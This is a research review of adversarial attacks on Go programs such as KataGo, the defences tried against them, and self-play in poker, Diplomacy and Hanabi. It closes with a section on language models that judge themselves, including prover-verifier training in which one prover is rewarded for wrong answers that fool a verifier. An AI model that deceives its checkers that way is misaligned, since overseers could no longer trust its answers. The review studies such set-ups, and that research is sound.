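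The adversary may have been at a disadvantage in these games because its search used KataGo's network to predict the humans' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the attack transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo.

These results are non-transitive. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best professionals, but those professionals would easily beat the adversary, which loses to novices. Under the Elo formula, the adversary's score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo at 4,096 visits would place it about 620 points above KataGo. Its games against humans place it thousands of points below, so no single rating can describe both results.

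The finding contradicts a strong reading of the "spinning top" hypothesis, in which general skill decides the result once players are good enough. KataGo is far above the level where cycles among players should have nearly disappeared, yet it loses to a novice with the right plan. The hypothesis may still fairly describe players who are not trying to beat one particular opponent. Go players had used KataGo heavily for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before the team trained a program to look for one.

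## Can the weakness be removed by more training or a different network?

Most amateurs can stop the ring attack once they know about it, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to make a superhuman program resist the attack too: training games that start from ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. The original adversary won few or no games against the defended programs, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, usually by capturing a slightly different ring.

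The researchers wanted a program that never loses through mistakes an ordinary player would avoid, and that can't be beaten reliably by an adversary trained with little compute. They attacked each defended program the way Wang and colleagues had attacked KataGo, by training an adversary against a frozen copy. To save computation, they started the new adversaries from the weights of existing ones.

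### Practice with rings

KataGo's developers had begun the first defence themselves in December 2022. The program started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's games instead of from an empty board, then played on against its copy and learned from the results as usual. Go players later found other kinds of rings, and the developers added positions with these too, raising the share of such games to a few tenths of a per cent.

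The defence took several hundred million training steps to have much effect against the original adversary. Without search, KataGo had lost every game to that adversary before the defence, but by May 2023 it won 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won almost half its games, and Tseng and colleagues did even better against later networks.

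| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained, ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained, ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained, ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained, no ring | 512 | 91% | 6% |
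| May 2024 | Retrained, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Retrained, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Each adversary's figure in the last column includes the compute used to train the earlier adversaries it started from. Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo than Wang and colleagues did, so the original adversary's share is 10 per cent here rather than 14.

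In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary then won 3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and the other won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The researchers needed only 293 more days on a V100 graphics processor to train the next successful adversary, which builds a bigger, more elongated ring and was still improving when they stopped training it.

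In the table, KataGo seems to become easier to beat at 65,536 visits between December and May, partly because the adversaries differ. The newer adversary won 35 per cent of its games against the December network, while the one trained specifically to beat that network won 27 per cent. Tseng and colleagues guess that the older adversary had settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

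These results show that KataGo's network can learn to judge the kinds of rings it has practised, but that it did not learn a rule that covers all rings. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying research problem is unsolved.

Wu thinks the weakness arises because ordinary rules of thumb fail for groups that loop back on themselves. For example, an enclosed empty point usually does not count as an eye if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, but a looped group can survive with two such "false" eyes. People also find this confusing at first but usually understand it after a few examples.

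A network apparently needs examples of many separate cases. Capturing races differ in the number of liberties, how many the two groups share, the size of the eyes, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. If six such features could each take five values, there would be 15,625 combinations. Training can cover most of the common combinations and still miss some that an adversary can find.

### Giving away two stones

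One of the successful adversaries did not use a ring at all. It relied on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position on the board. The attack works as follows:

1. The adversary prepares a group that is dead but would live if it gained one more eye.
2. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own stones there, for no good reason, and the adversary captures both.
3. KataGo would now like to capture one stone in return, but this would recreate an earlier position, so the move is illegal.
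4. The adversary completes its second eye, and the dead group comes back to life.

Tseng and colleagues call this the gift attack. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves those rules forbid. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the superko rule.

Because of this exploit, removing every ring error would still not make KataGo safe. The ring training probably did not create the new weakness, because KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions. The gift attack was less effective than the ring attacks were against deep search. Pelrine made it work by hand when KataGo used one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

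### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a per cent of the training games may simply be too little practice. Tseng and colleagues therefore used a much larger share and let KataGo play directly against adversaries. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. KataGo trains until its results against the latest adversary stop improving. It plays 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
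2. The adversary trains against the new, frozen KataGo until it wins most games at a chosen search level or uses up its computing budget.

The 18 per cent was a compromise. KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so about 90 per cent of its training data still came from self-play. In preliminary tests, KataGo often became much weaker against its earlier version when the self-play share was 80 per cent or less, and it learned to stop the attack more slowly when the share was 95 per cent or more.

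The defence worked well against adversaries that KataGo had already met. With 256 visits, each new version soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the latest adversary, though rarely all of them. It also continued to beat the earlier ones, because games from all previous rounds stayed in the training data and kept KataGo from forgetting old attacks.

But the ninth adversary, which trained against the final KataGo, won 59 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Like the eight before it, it captured rings. The main differences between the adversaries, which hardly matter to a human defender, were in what they built inside the ring: a large group in one round, a small one in another, and a diamond of stones in the last.

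Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings, and it too learned to capture them. It won 81 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, after training with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train that KataGo and its opponents. The other began each game by passing several times and won 91 per cent at 512 visits. Both were much weaker against deeper search, winning 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096 visits.

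A general shortage of rings does not easily explain the failure. Rings probably occur in fewer than one ordinary game in 1,000, but 18 per cent of the games in this training were against an adversary. If nearly all of those contained a ring, rings were well over 100 times as common in this training as in ordinary games. That should have greatly improved an evaluation that treated all rings alike. But for this network, a ring with an unfamiliar interior seems to have been a new kind of position, and such rings remained rare.

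More varied adversaries might still have helped. Each of the nine started from the previous one, and three never became effective when KataGo searched with even 16 visits, so some rounds gave KataGo little useful practice. The nine attacking steps were the bottleneck, taking 5,114 V100 days, about 18 times the 282 that the nine defensive steps took.

The training also appears to have reduced KataGo's general strength. At 4,096 visits each, the June 2022 KataGo beat the final version in 66 per cent of games, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The adversary games may not explain all of the loss, because the researchers had switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to simplify the experiment. But the result helps explain why KataGo's developer kept the share of special games so small. Tseng and colleagues wrote that they were more willing than the developer to give up some average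 strength for robustness.

### A network that sees the whole board

Wu had suggested that rings cause trouble partly because KataGo's network was convolutional and passed information between neighbouring points. In a transformer, every point can draw on information from the whole board in a single layer. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research team, gives this as the reason the team expected a transformer to cope better.

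Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program from scratch by self-play for 563 V100 GPU days. They estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, beat this program in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Pelrine also reproduced this attack by hand.

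The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional network. The result does not settle whether the choice of network matters, because the transformer had received less than 3 per cent as much training as the June 2022 KataGo. Tseng and colleagues say that a much deeper transformer or another design might solve the problem. The adversary's extra training took about 409 V100 days, almost three quarters of the compute used to train the transformer, and the adversary had already trained for 2,223 days against KataGo.

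A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers seems to help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a hybrid on the same million games between strong human players. Each network played the original adversary 720 times, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring pattern. The adversary succeeded in 70.4 per cent of games against the convolutional network and 23.9 per cent against the hybrid.

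The hybrid still evaluated the rings poorly. Both networks predicted who would own the stones at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, but a network that always output 0 (undecided) would have an error of 1. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, and the other defences had failed only when someone trained a new adversary against them.

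### Is self-play itself the cause?

Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may explore too little. It can then settle on a way of judging groups that works well against copies of itself but fails for ring-shaped groups. The researchers also mention that deep learning in general may produce such errors. They did not train a program without self-play to test these explanations.

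One of their failed runs supports the suspicion. They tried to train an adversary that started with KataGo's own weights, but its win rate did not improve in 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had made clear progress. If a strong, conventional player is a bad starting point for discovering the ring attack, copies of KataGo are unlikely to discover it by playing each other. But the researchers stopped this run early, so it might have succeeded with more training.

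The experiment by Ju and colleagues is evidence that the weakness can arise without self-play. Their convolutional network learned only from human games, yet it lost most of its games from the ring positions. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples may be enough to produce the error. The comparison with KataGo is loose, however, because this network was much weaker and some of its losses may have had little to do with rings.

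A lack of exploration also cannot fully explain why the defences failed. It explains why the original training games contained no rings, but KataGo's developers then added them, and the nine-round experiment added an opponent with a completely different style. KataGo learned to handle the examples but still misjudged close variants, so the network's failure to generalise from one ring to another needs a separate explanation.

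Someone could test the suspicion directly by training the same network against a varied population of opponents, as in league training, and then attacking it with the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying such methods, and also the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that approximates a Nash equilibrium. They also suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less computation, so that a program could train against many more of them.

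### What the defences achieved

The defences made KataGo harder to exploit, especially when it searched deeply. The original adversary had won 72 per cent of its games against the undefended program at 10 million visits. None of the new adversaries did that well against a defended KataGo, even at 65,536 visits. One of them built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, which may mean that the defensive training had made many other shapes ineffective.

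Extra search was still a weak remedy against the best adversaries. Tseng and colleagues found that although the strongest adversaries were poor Go players, the defended programs needed more search to beat them than to beat copies of themselves with a fixed number of visits.

Finding an exploit also took more computation than before, as *Beyond the Board* reports. Training the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 V100 days in total, 65 per cent more than the original adversary. But KataGo's own training computation had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the adversary's total fell slightly as a percentage of it, from 10 to 9 per cent. An attacker who already had the 2023 adversary needed less than 1 per cent.

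The difficulty for a human player varied widely. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before beating the December 2023 network, at 512 visits, with one of the new ring attacks. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine succeeded with the larger ring on the third attempt, even though KataGo had 4,096 visits.

A low win rate against deep search does not prove safety, because an adversary's progress in training is hard to predict. The original adversary began to win against strong search only late in its training. The two fresh adversaries that won only 4 and 5 per cent of games at 4,096 visits might have reached a permanent limit, or they might have improved with more training.

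The defender has one clear advantage, since training against an attack that no longer changes takes little compute. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while attackers are still probing it. KataGo's community already does something similar, but more slowly. In *go lives*, Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed by Lantz, says that enthusiasts collect positions KataGo misjudges so that it can train on them. He says any exploit will therefore be short-lived, but this method works only for exploits that someone reports.

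### KataGo in late 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. The release notes up to *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) include two relevant changes to its search. In one, the default since April 2025, KataGo examines both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game, provided it has enough visits. This addresses the kind of decision that the first adversary exploited, though the notes do not mention that attack.

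The other change, from October 2025, is an experimental evaluation cache for blind spots that users find during analysis. If a user follows a line of play until KataGo finds a strong move it had missed, the cache makes the search much more likely to find that move again from earlier positions. The feature is off by default. It helps when studying a finished game, but in a match, a program that detects the danger to its ring one move too late cannot take back its last move.

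The bigger change is the switch to transformers. KataGo's developers released the first version that could run them on 29 July 2026, described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and began moving self-play to them on 25 August. By 15 September, the developers had found signs of training problems and thought the transformers were probably still weaker than they should be. A transformer now has the highest reliable rating on the project's site, but a rating among KataGo networks is little evidence of resistance to rings.

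Neither the training site nor the release notes up to May 2026 report a test of the current networks against cyclic play. Tseng and colleagues' transformer is a reason not to assume the new design is immune, but it came from a much smaller project, and KataGo's networks also benefit from years of training on cyclic positions.

The Go players Morse and Ke Jie have different views. Morse says the obvious ring trick no longer works on KataGo, but believes it has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand. Ke Jie thinks "playing dumb" still works. Neither gives results against a named current network.

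The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo released a larger type of network that month, but they left it out because their attack software would have needed extra work to run it. A useful test of today's KataGo would require training a new adversary against the transformer, since the old adversaries had already stopped winning against networks that newly trained ones could beat.

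## What changes with hidden information, several players or shared goals?

In Go, chess and backgammon, every position has a minimax value that doesn't depend on who is playing, so there is a correct value for an evaluation function to learn. In games with hidden cards, more than two players or a shared goal, the same position can have different values with different groups of players, even if everyone plays perfectly from then on.

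### What a poker hand is worth

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and your opponent bets another 100 in the last round. Your hand beats a bluff and loses to everything else. If a share $b$ of the opponent's bets here are bluffs, calling is worth

$$200\,b-100\,(1-b)=300\,b-100$$

Folding is worth 0. Calling loses 100 chips on average against someone who never bluffs, breaks even against someone who bluffs a third of the time, and gains 50 against someone who bluffs half the time. You see the same cards and bets in all three cases, but the opponents would have played other hands differently, so you can't assign the situation a value until you specify the opponent's policy. Self-play uses the bluffing rate of the program's own copies.

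The program's own policy matters too. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner takes one point from the loser, or two if either player chose scissors. The best policy plays rock and paper 40 per cent of the time each and scissors 20 per cent. Against this policy, all three moves have an average result of 0. A program that looks one move ahead using these correct values therefore rates the moves equally and can't work out the 40-40-20 mixture from them. If it plays each move a third of the time, an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of a third of a point per round. In chess, by contrast, knowing the correct values of the next positions would be enough for perfect play.

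### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown, Sandholm and Amos solve this problem by giving each position at the end of the search several values. Their poker program, Modicum, works as follows:

1. Before play, it computes a rough approximation of an equilibrium for the whole game, called the blueprint.
2. It prepares several ways for the opponent to play the rest of the game. Some of these are the blueprint with higher probabilities for folding, calling or raising.
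3. For each position where the search stops, it estimates the result of the blueprint against each of these continuations.
4. It solves the shortened game on the assumption that the opponent will pick the continuation that suits them best. The opponent must make the same choice in all positions that they cannot tell apart, since otherwise they would be playing as if they could see the program's cards.

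In the rock-paper-scissors example, the continuations could be "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". Playing each move a third of the time now loses to "always rock", so the search finds the 40-40-20 mixture instead. The researchers prove that with enough continuations, the solution is part of an equilibrium for the whole game. In practice a few were enough, because the opponent chooses separately in each situation, so ten continuations in 100 situations allow 10^100 combinations.

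The table shows Modicum's results in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against the winners of the 2016 and 2018 computer poker competitions. Results are in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
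| Search with several values per position | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Modicum needed 700 processor-core hours of preparation, compared with about two million for Baby Tartanian8. In a test of exploitability on a smaller poker game, the program had to answer a bet of an unfamiliar size. Search with one value per position did worse than treating the bet as one of a familiar size. With 16 values, the program was almost as hard to exploit as if it had prepared for that bet. The method requires a reasonably good blueprint, because the values are calculated as if the program itself will follow it.

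### Evaluating beliefs instead of cards

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, instead redefine a position. They imagine a game in which two players each have one of 52 cards, which only a referee can see. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the actual card. Everyone can then work out how likely each player is to hold each card. A position now consists of the public bets and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player.

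This game is strategically the same as the original but has no private information. With two opposed players, each of these public belief states has a single minimax value. In the calling example, the bluffing share $b$ would be part of the position. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a value network for such games must take both players' beliefs as input, because the public bets alone have no well-defined value.

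The 2020 program ReBeL learns its evaluation by self-play. It solves a short look-ahead from the current belief state, trains the value network on the result, and continues from one of the belief states at the end of the look-ahead. In Texas hold'em, it beat Dong Kim, one of the best human specialists, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. In a smaller version of the game, a network trained on random belief states learned nothing useful. Self-play's narrow training distribution helped here because most random belief states never come up in sensible play.

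ReBeL does not know the probabilities with which a real opponent chooses each action, so it has to assume them. If it always used the final result of its calculation, an opponent could exploit it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, ReBeL might calculate that the opponent plays rock 40.01 per cent of the time, and might then always play paper. An opponent who knew this would always play scissors. ReBeL therefore stops its calculation at a random step and uses the beliefs from that step, which makes its play close to an equilibrium on average.

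ReBeL's values can be wrong about an actual opponent's cards and still protect the program. The proof of this covers only two-player zero-sum games, and it assumes that the value network's error is small in every belief state at the end of a look-ahead. As in Go, nobody can check that assumption for the full game.

### Winning more from weak players

An equilibrium policy wins less than it could from a player who folds too often. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained an agent that also uses earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against its strongest past versions, a wider range of old copies, and hand-made weak players, including one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds. The table shows average winnings per hand in Leduc hold'em, a poker game played with a six-card deck.

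| Policy | Against 8 weak players from training | Against 12 new weak players |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without access to earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium policy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Best response to each player | 1.53 | 1.92 |

About half of the agent's winnings depended on its record of earlier hands. It won slightly more from the new players than from the familiar ones, but the new players were easier to exploit. It won 72 per cent of what a best response would win against the familiar players and 60 per cent against the new ones. Against the equilibrium policy, it lost slightly.

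All the weak players in the Leduc test had fixed habits. Murgoci and colleagues did not test a cleverer opponent, which could fold too often until the agent adjusted and then exploit the adjustment. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a search method for larger games that exploits an opponent's mistakes, including those that occur deeper in the game than the search looks, while remaining robust against rational opponents.

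### A third player

With three players, the value of a position can depend on the choice of a player who has nothing left to gain. Suppose Carol can no longer win, but her last move decides whether Ann or Ben does. Any move is perfect play for Carol because she loses either way, so Ann's position could be worth 1 (a win), 0 (a loss) or anything in between. This can't happen with two opposed players, because a choice that doesn't affect one player's result can't affect the other's.

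Self-play can work with more than two players, and it has produced programs that beat elite humans at six-player poker. The board game Diplomacy is harder because players need help from their rivals. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version they cannot exchange messages. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. If two players want to attack a third, either can lead while the other supports, but the attack fails unless both expect the same arrangement.

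Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In each position, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium one move ahead and trains its value network on the result. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it had a luck-adjusted average score of 78 per cent over 26 games against top human players, who had been free to practise against it beforehand. But an adversary trained against the fixed program won 90.5 per cent of its games, which shows that DORA was far from an equilibrium even though it was superhuman.

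In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. An agent exactly as good as the others would score 14.3 per cent. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
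| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the agents are mismatched and not simply weak. If one run had produced the better player, that player should have scored above 14.3 per cent among copies of the other. But each did badly among copies of the other, presumably because the two agents had learned different ways of working together. Each agent's evaluation may be accurate when that agent plays all seven countries.

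The starting point of training also mattered. Another agent started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose moves during training. It scored 36.3 per cent among six SearchBots but only 3.2 per cent among six copies of DORA.

### Anchoring self-play to human moves

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play close to human habits throughout training. Each player $i$ in their method maximises

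$$\tilde u_i=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected result when player $i$ uses policy $\pi_i$ and the others use $\pi_{-i}$. The policy $\tau_i$ imitates human players, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from it. The weight $\lambda$ determines how strongly departures are penalized. If the value $u(a)$ of each move $a$ stays fixed, the policy that best balances the expected result against closeness to human play chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$.

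Suppose humans choose one move 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, but the rarer move is better by 0.02. The policy plays the better move 12 per cent of the time with $\lambda=0.1$, 45 per cent with $\lambda=0.01$, and practically always with $\lambda=0.0001$.

The program, Diplodocus, assumes that other players have different values of $\lambda$, with some staying close to human habits and others mainly playing to win. It uses a low $\lambda$ for most of its own moves. Its value network therefore learns the value of positions when the other players play well but still recognisably like humans.

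Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The two versions had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for DORA and 23 per cent for a program trained only to do well against an imitation of human play. Each program played 50 games, and the standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the lead over DORA is clear, but the lead over the program trained against imitated play could be luck. In larger tests against a mix of other programs, the two versions scored 29 and 28 per cent, and the program trained against imitated play scored 18 per cent.

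Human games help less if they only provide the starting point for training. An agent that began with human-trained networks but then learned by ordinary self-play scored 15 per cent in the tests against other programs, hardly more than DORA's 13. Its predictions of human moves also became less accurate during training.

### Partners who expect different things

When players share a goal, the value of a move can depend on the partner, even in a very simple game. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and the program correctly learns that this lever is worth 1 when it plays with its copy. With a separately trained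 program, which may have settled on any of the nine, the same lever is worth only about 0.11 on average. Two strangers do better if both choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that stands out, but ordinary self-play would never choose it.

A partner's mistakes also hurt the program, whereas an opponent's mistakes help it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that guarantees at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it aims for 8 points but gets 1 if its partner makes a mistake.

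Carroll and colleagues then tested agents in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. They trained one model to imitate the players in half of their recorded human games, and a second model on the other half to serve as a test partner. Agents trained with copies of themselves did extremely well with those copies but far worse with the test partner. Agents trained with the first human model did much better with the test partner.

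A study with 60 people gave a similar but weaker result. The agent trained with a human model did better than the self-play agent overall (p = 0.01). It was ahead of both agents trained without human data in three of the five kitchens and about level with the better of them in the other two. This analysis left out games in which people did not seem to be trying to cooperate, and with those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Unlike the human model, real people also learned to work around the agents' habits.

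In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the upper of two pots. It stood waiting for a person to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the lower one. A planning program that computes a nearly optimal joint plan from any position also did much worse with the human model, because its plans relied on the partner moving as efficiently as it did. The program needs no training games, so a lack of practice in such situations may not fully explain the self-play agent's behavior.

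### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited number of hints to tell one another the colours or numbers of their cards, and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Players can agree that a hint means more than its literal content, and self-play agents invent such conventions. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and a separately trained partner took this to mean "play your second card".

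Other-Play prevents many of these conventions by shuffling the colours separately for each agent in every training game. An agent that uses "red" to mean "play your second card" will then often meet a partner for whom the same hint appears as blue. The agent looks for the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\;J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $J$ is the expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two partners' parts of the policy, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling from the set $\Phi$ of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. The table shows average scores. The extra task is to predict which cards can be played or discarded.

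| Training method | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Judging by the scores with training partners, the four methods are practically equal. With strangers, the scores range from 2.52 to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents of the same design from other training runs, so doing well with such agents does not guarantee doing well with people. Other-Play also does not remove some conventions. For example, an agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean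 "play your fifth card", because shuffling the colours does not affect this.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found a similar gap in three-player Hanabi. Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with separately trained agents and 12.18 in teams with a bot that imitates human play.

### Cooperation with strangers in 2026

Recent work has improved cooperation with unfamiliar partners, but the partner's conventions still matter. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models write programs that play Hanabi. A program written by Anthropic's model Fable scored 14.87 with an unfamiliar bot that follows conventions used by human players. An agent trained with off-belief learning, which starts from play without conventions and builds on it in steps, scored only 5.19 with the same bot. The program and the agent had similar scores with two other bots. When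 the researchers gave Fable a description of the first bot's conventions, the score with that bot rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scored with a copy of itself. Fable had presumably learned much about how people play and cooperate from human writing, so its success does not show that self-play alone has improved.

Carroll and colleagues suggested that training one Overcooked agent on many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the training partners. In its study, 73 people played with its agent and with agents from five earlier methods, and its agent did best.

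### Wrong about the game or wrong about the partner

KataGo's evaluation gave it a 99 per cent chance of winning just before it lost a ring of stones. This was a factual error, because the position was lost against correct play. A corrected evaluation would be better against every strong opponent.

In the lever game, the program's value of 1 contains no such error. More search, more self-play or a better network would only confirm it. To predict the result with a stranger, the program needs information about that player, such as records of human games or a description of the player's conventions. Fable's score with the unfamiliar bot rose by more than five points after it learned something about its partner, without learning anything new about the rules of Hanabi.

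## What do the games suggest about language models that learn to judge by playing themselves?

In Go, the rules decide who won a finished game. If KataGo misjudges a ring of stones for most of a training game and then loses the ring, the result contradicts its estimate and the network learns from it. A language model that judges essays or arguments may have nothing outside itself to correct it. If it is its own judge, it is trained much like a Go program that uses its own value head to decide who won each game, and more games would make that program more confident without making it more accurate.

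Some methods check a model's answers without relying on the model's own evaluation. For example, a computer can run a program against tests or verify a proof written in the formal language Lean. The lessons from games apply most directly to these methods.

### Judges, checkers and challengers

For a language model, a question and a proposed answer together correspond to a position in a game, and a judge is an evaluation function that scores the pair. In the simplest set-up, a model scores its own answers. *SPADE* (2026) describes an early example from 2024, Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which a model was trained on its judgements of its own outputs to improve both its answers and its judging.

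Another set-up, the prover-verifier game, pairs a model that solves problems with a verifier that it tries to convince. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2024 on school mathematics. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. One kind of prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and another for wrong solutions that fooled it. In debate, a related method, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a judge. When researchers at New York University trained debaters through self-play in 2024, the judge's verdicts on reading-comprehension questions became more accurate. Accuracy did not improve when they trained a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent.

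In challenger-solver training, one copy of a model sets tasks and another solves them.

| Set-up | Evaluation function | Opponent | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model scores its own answers | A vote among its answers, its confidence or its verdict | None, though the answers change to raise the score | Known answers to some questions |
| Solver and checker | The checker's estimate that an answer is correct | The solver, which gains by convincing the checker | Known answers to some questions |
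| Challenger and solver | One score for the solver's answers and another for the challenger's tasks | The challenger, which gains when the solver often fails | Running code or verifying a formal proof |

### Language models that play real games

The comparison with game programs is closest when a language model plays actual games, because the rules still decide the result. Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on either tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker (*MARSHAL*, 2025). For each game, they trained one version against itself and another against a fixed expert, which was a tree search in tic-tac-toe and an exact equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker.

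The table shows how the players then did in these games and in three new ones. Scores run from 0, the worst result the researchers observed, to 100, the best possible. For the competitive games, each score averages the results from moving first and moving second.

| Training | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Connect Four | Leduc hold'em | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, self-play | 53.7 | 38.8 | 22.8 | 43.0 | 29.8 |
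| Tic-tac-toe, fixed expert | 65.0 | 46.0 | 13.0 | 41.5 | 12.2 |
| Kuhn poker, self-play | 47.7 | 50.8 | 20.2 | 63.0 | 29.4 |
| Kuhn poker, fixed expert | 0 | 45.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed expert leads to overfitting, but the tic-tac-toe results only partly support this. The player trained against the expert was better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play player, though one of the two test opponents was the expert it had trained against. It was much worse at Connect Four and Hanabi, better at Kuhn poker, and about level at Leduc hold'em.

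In Kuhn poker, the player trained by self-play did better even against the equilibrium policy that the other player had trained against, much as in the card game Big 2. The model in the last row may have scored zeros because it stopped producing valid moves, which is a simpler explanation than a narrow style of play. A player that was only weak would probably have done better than the worst observed result in at least one game.

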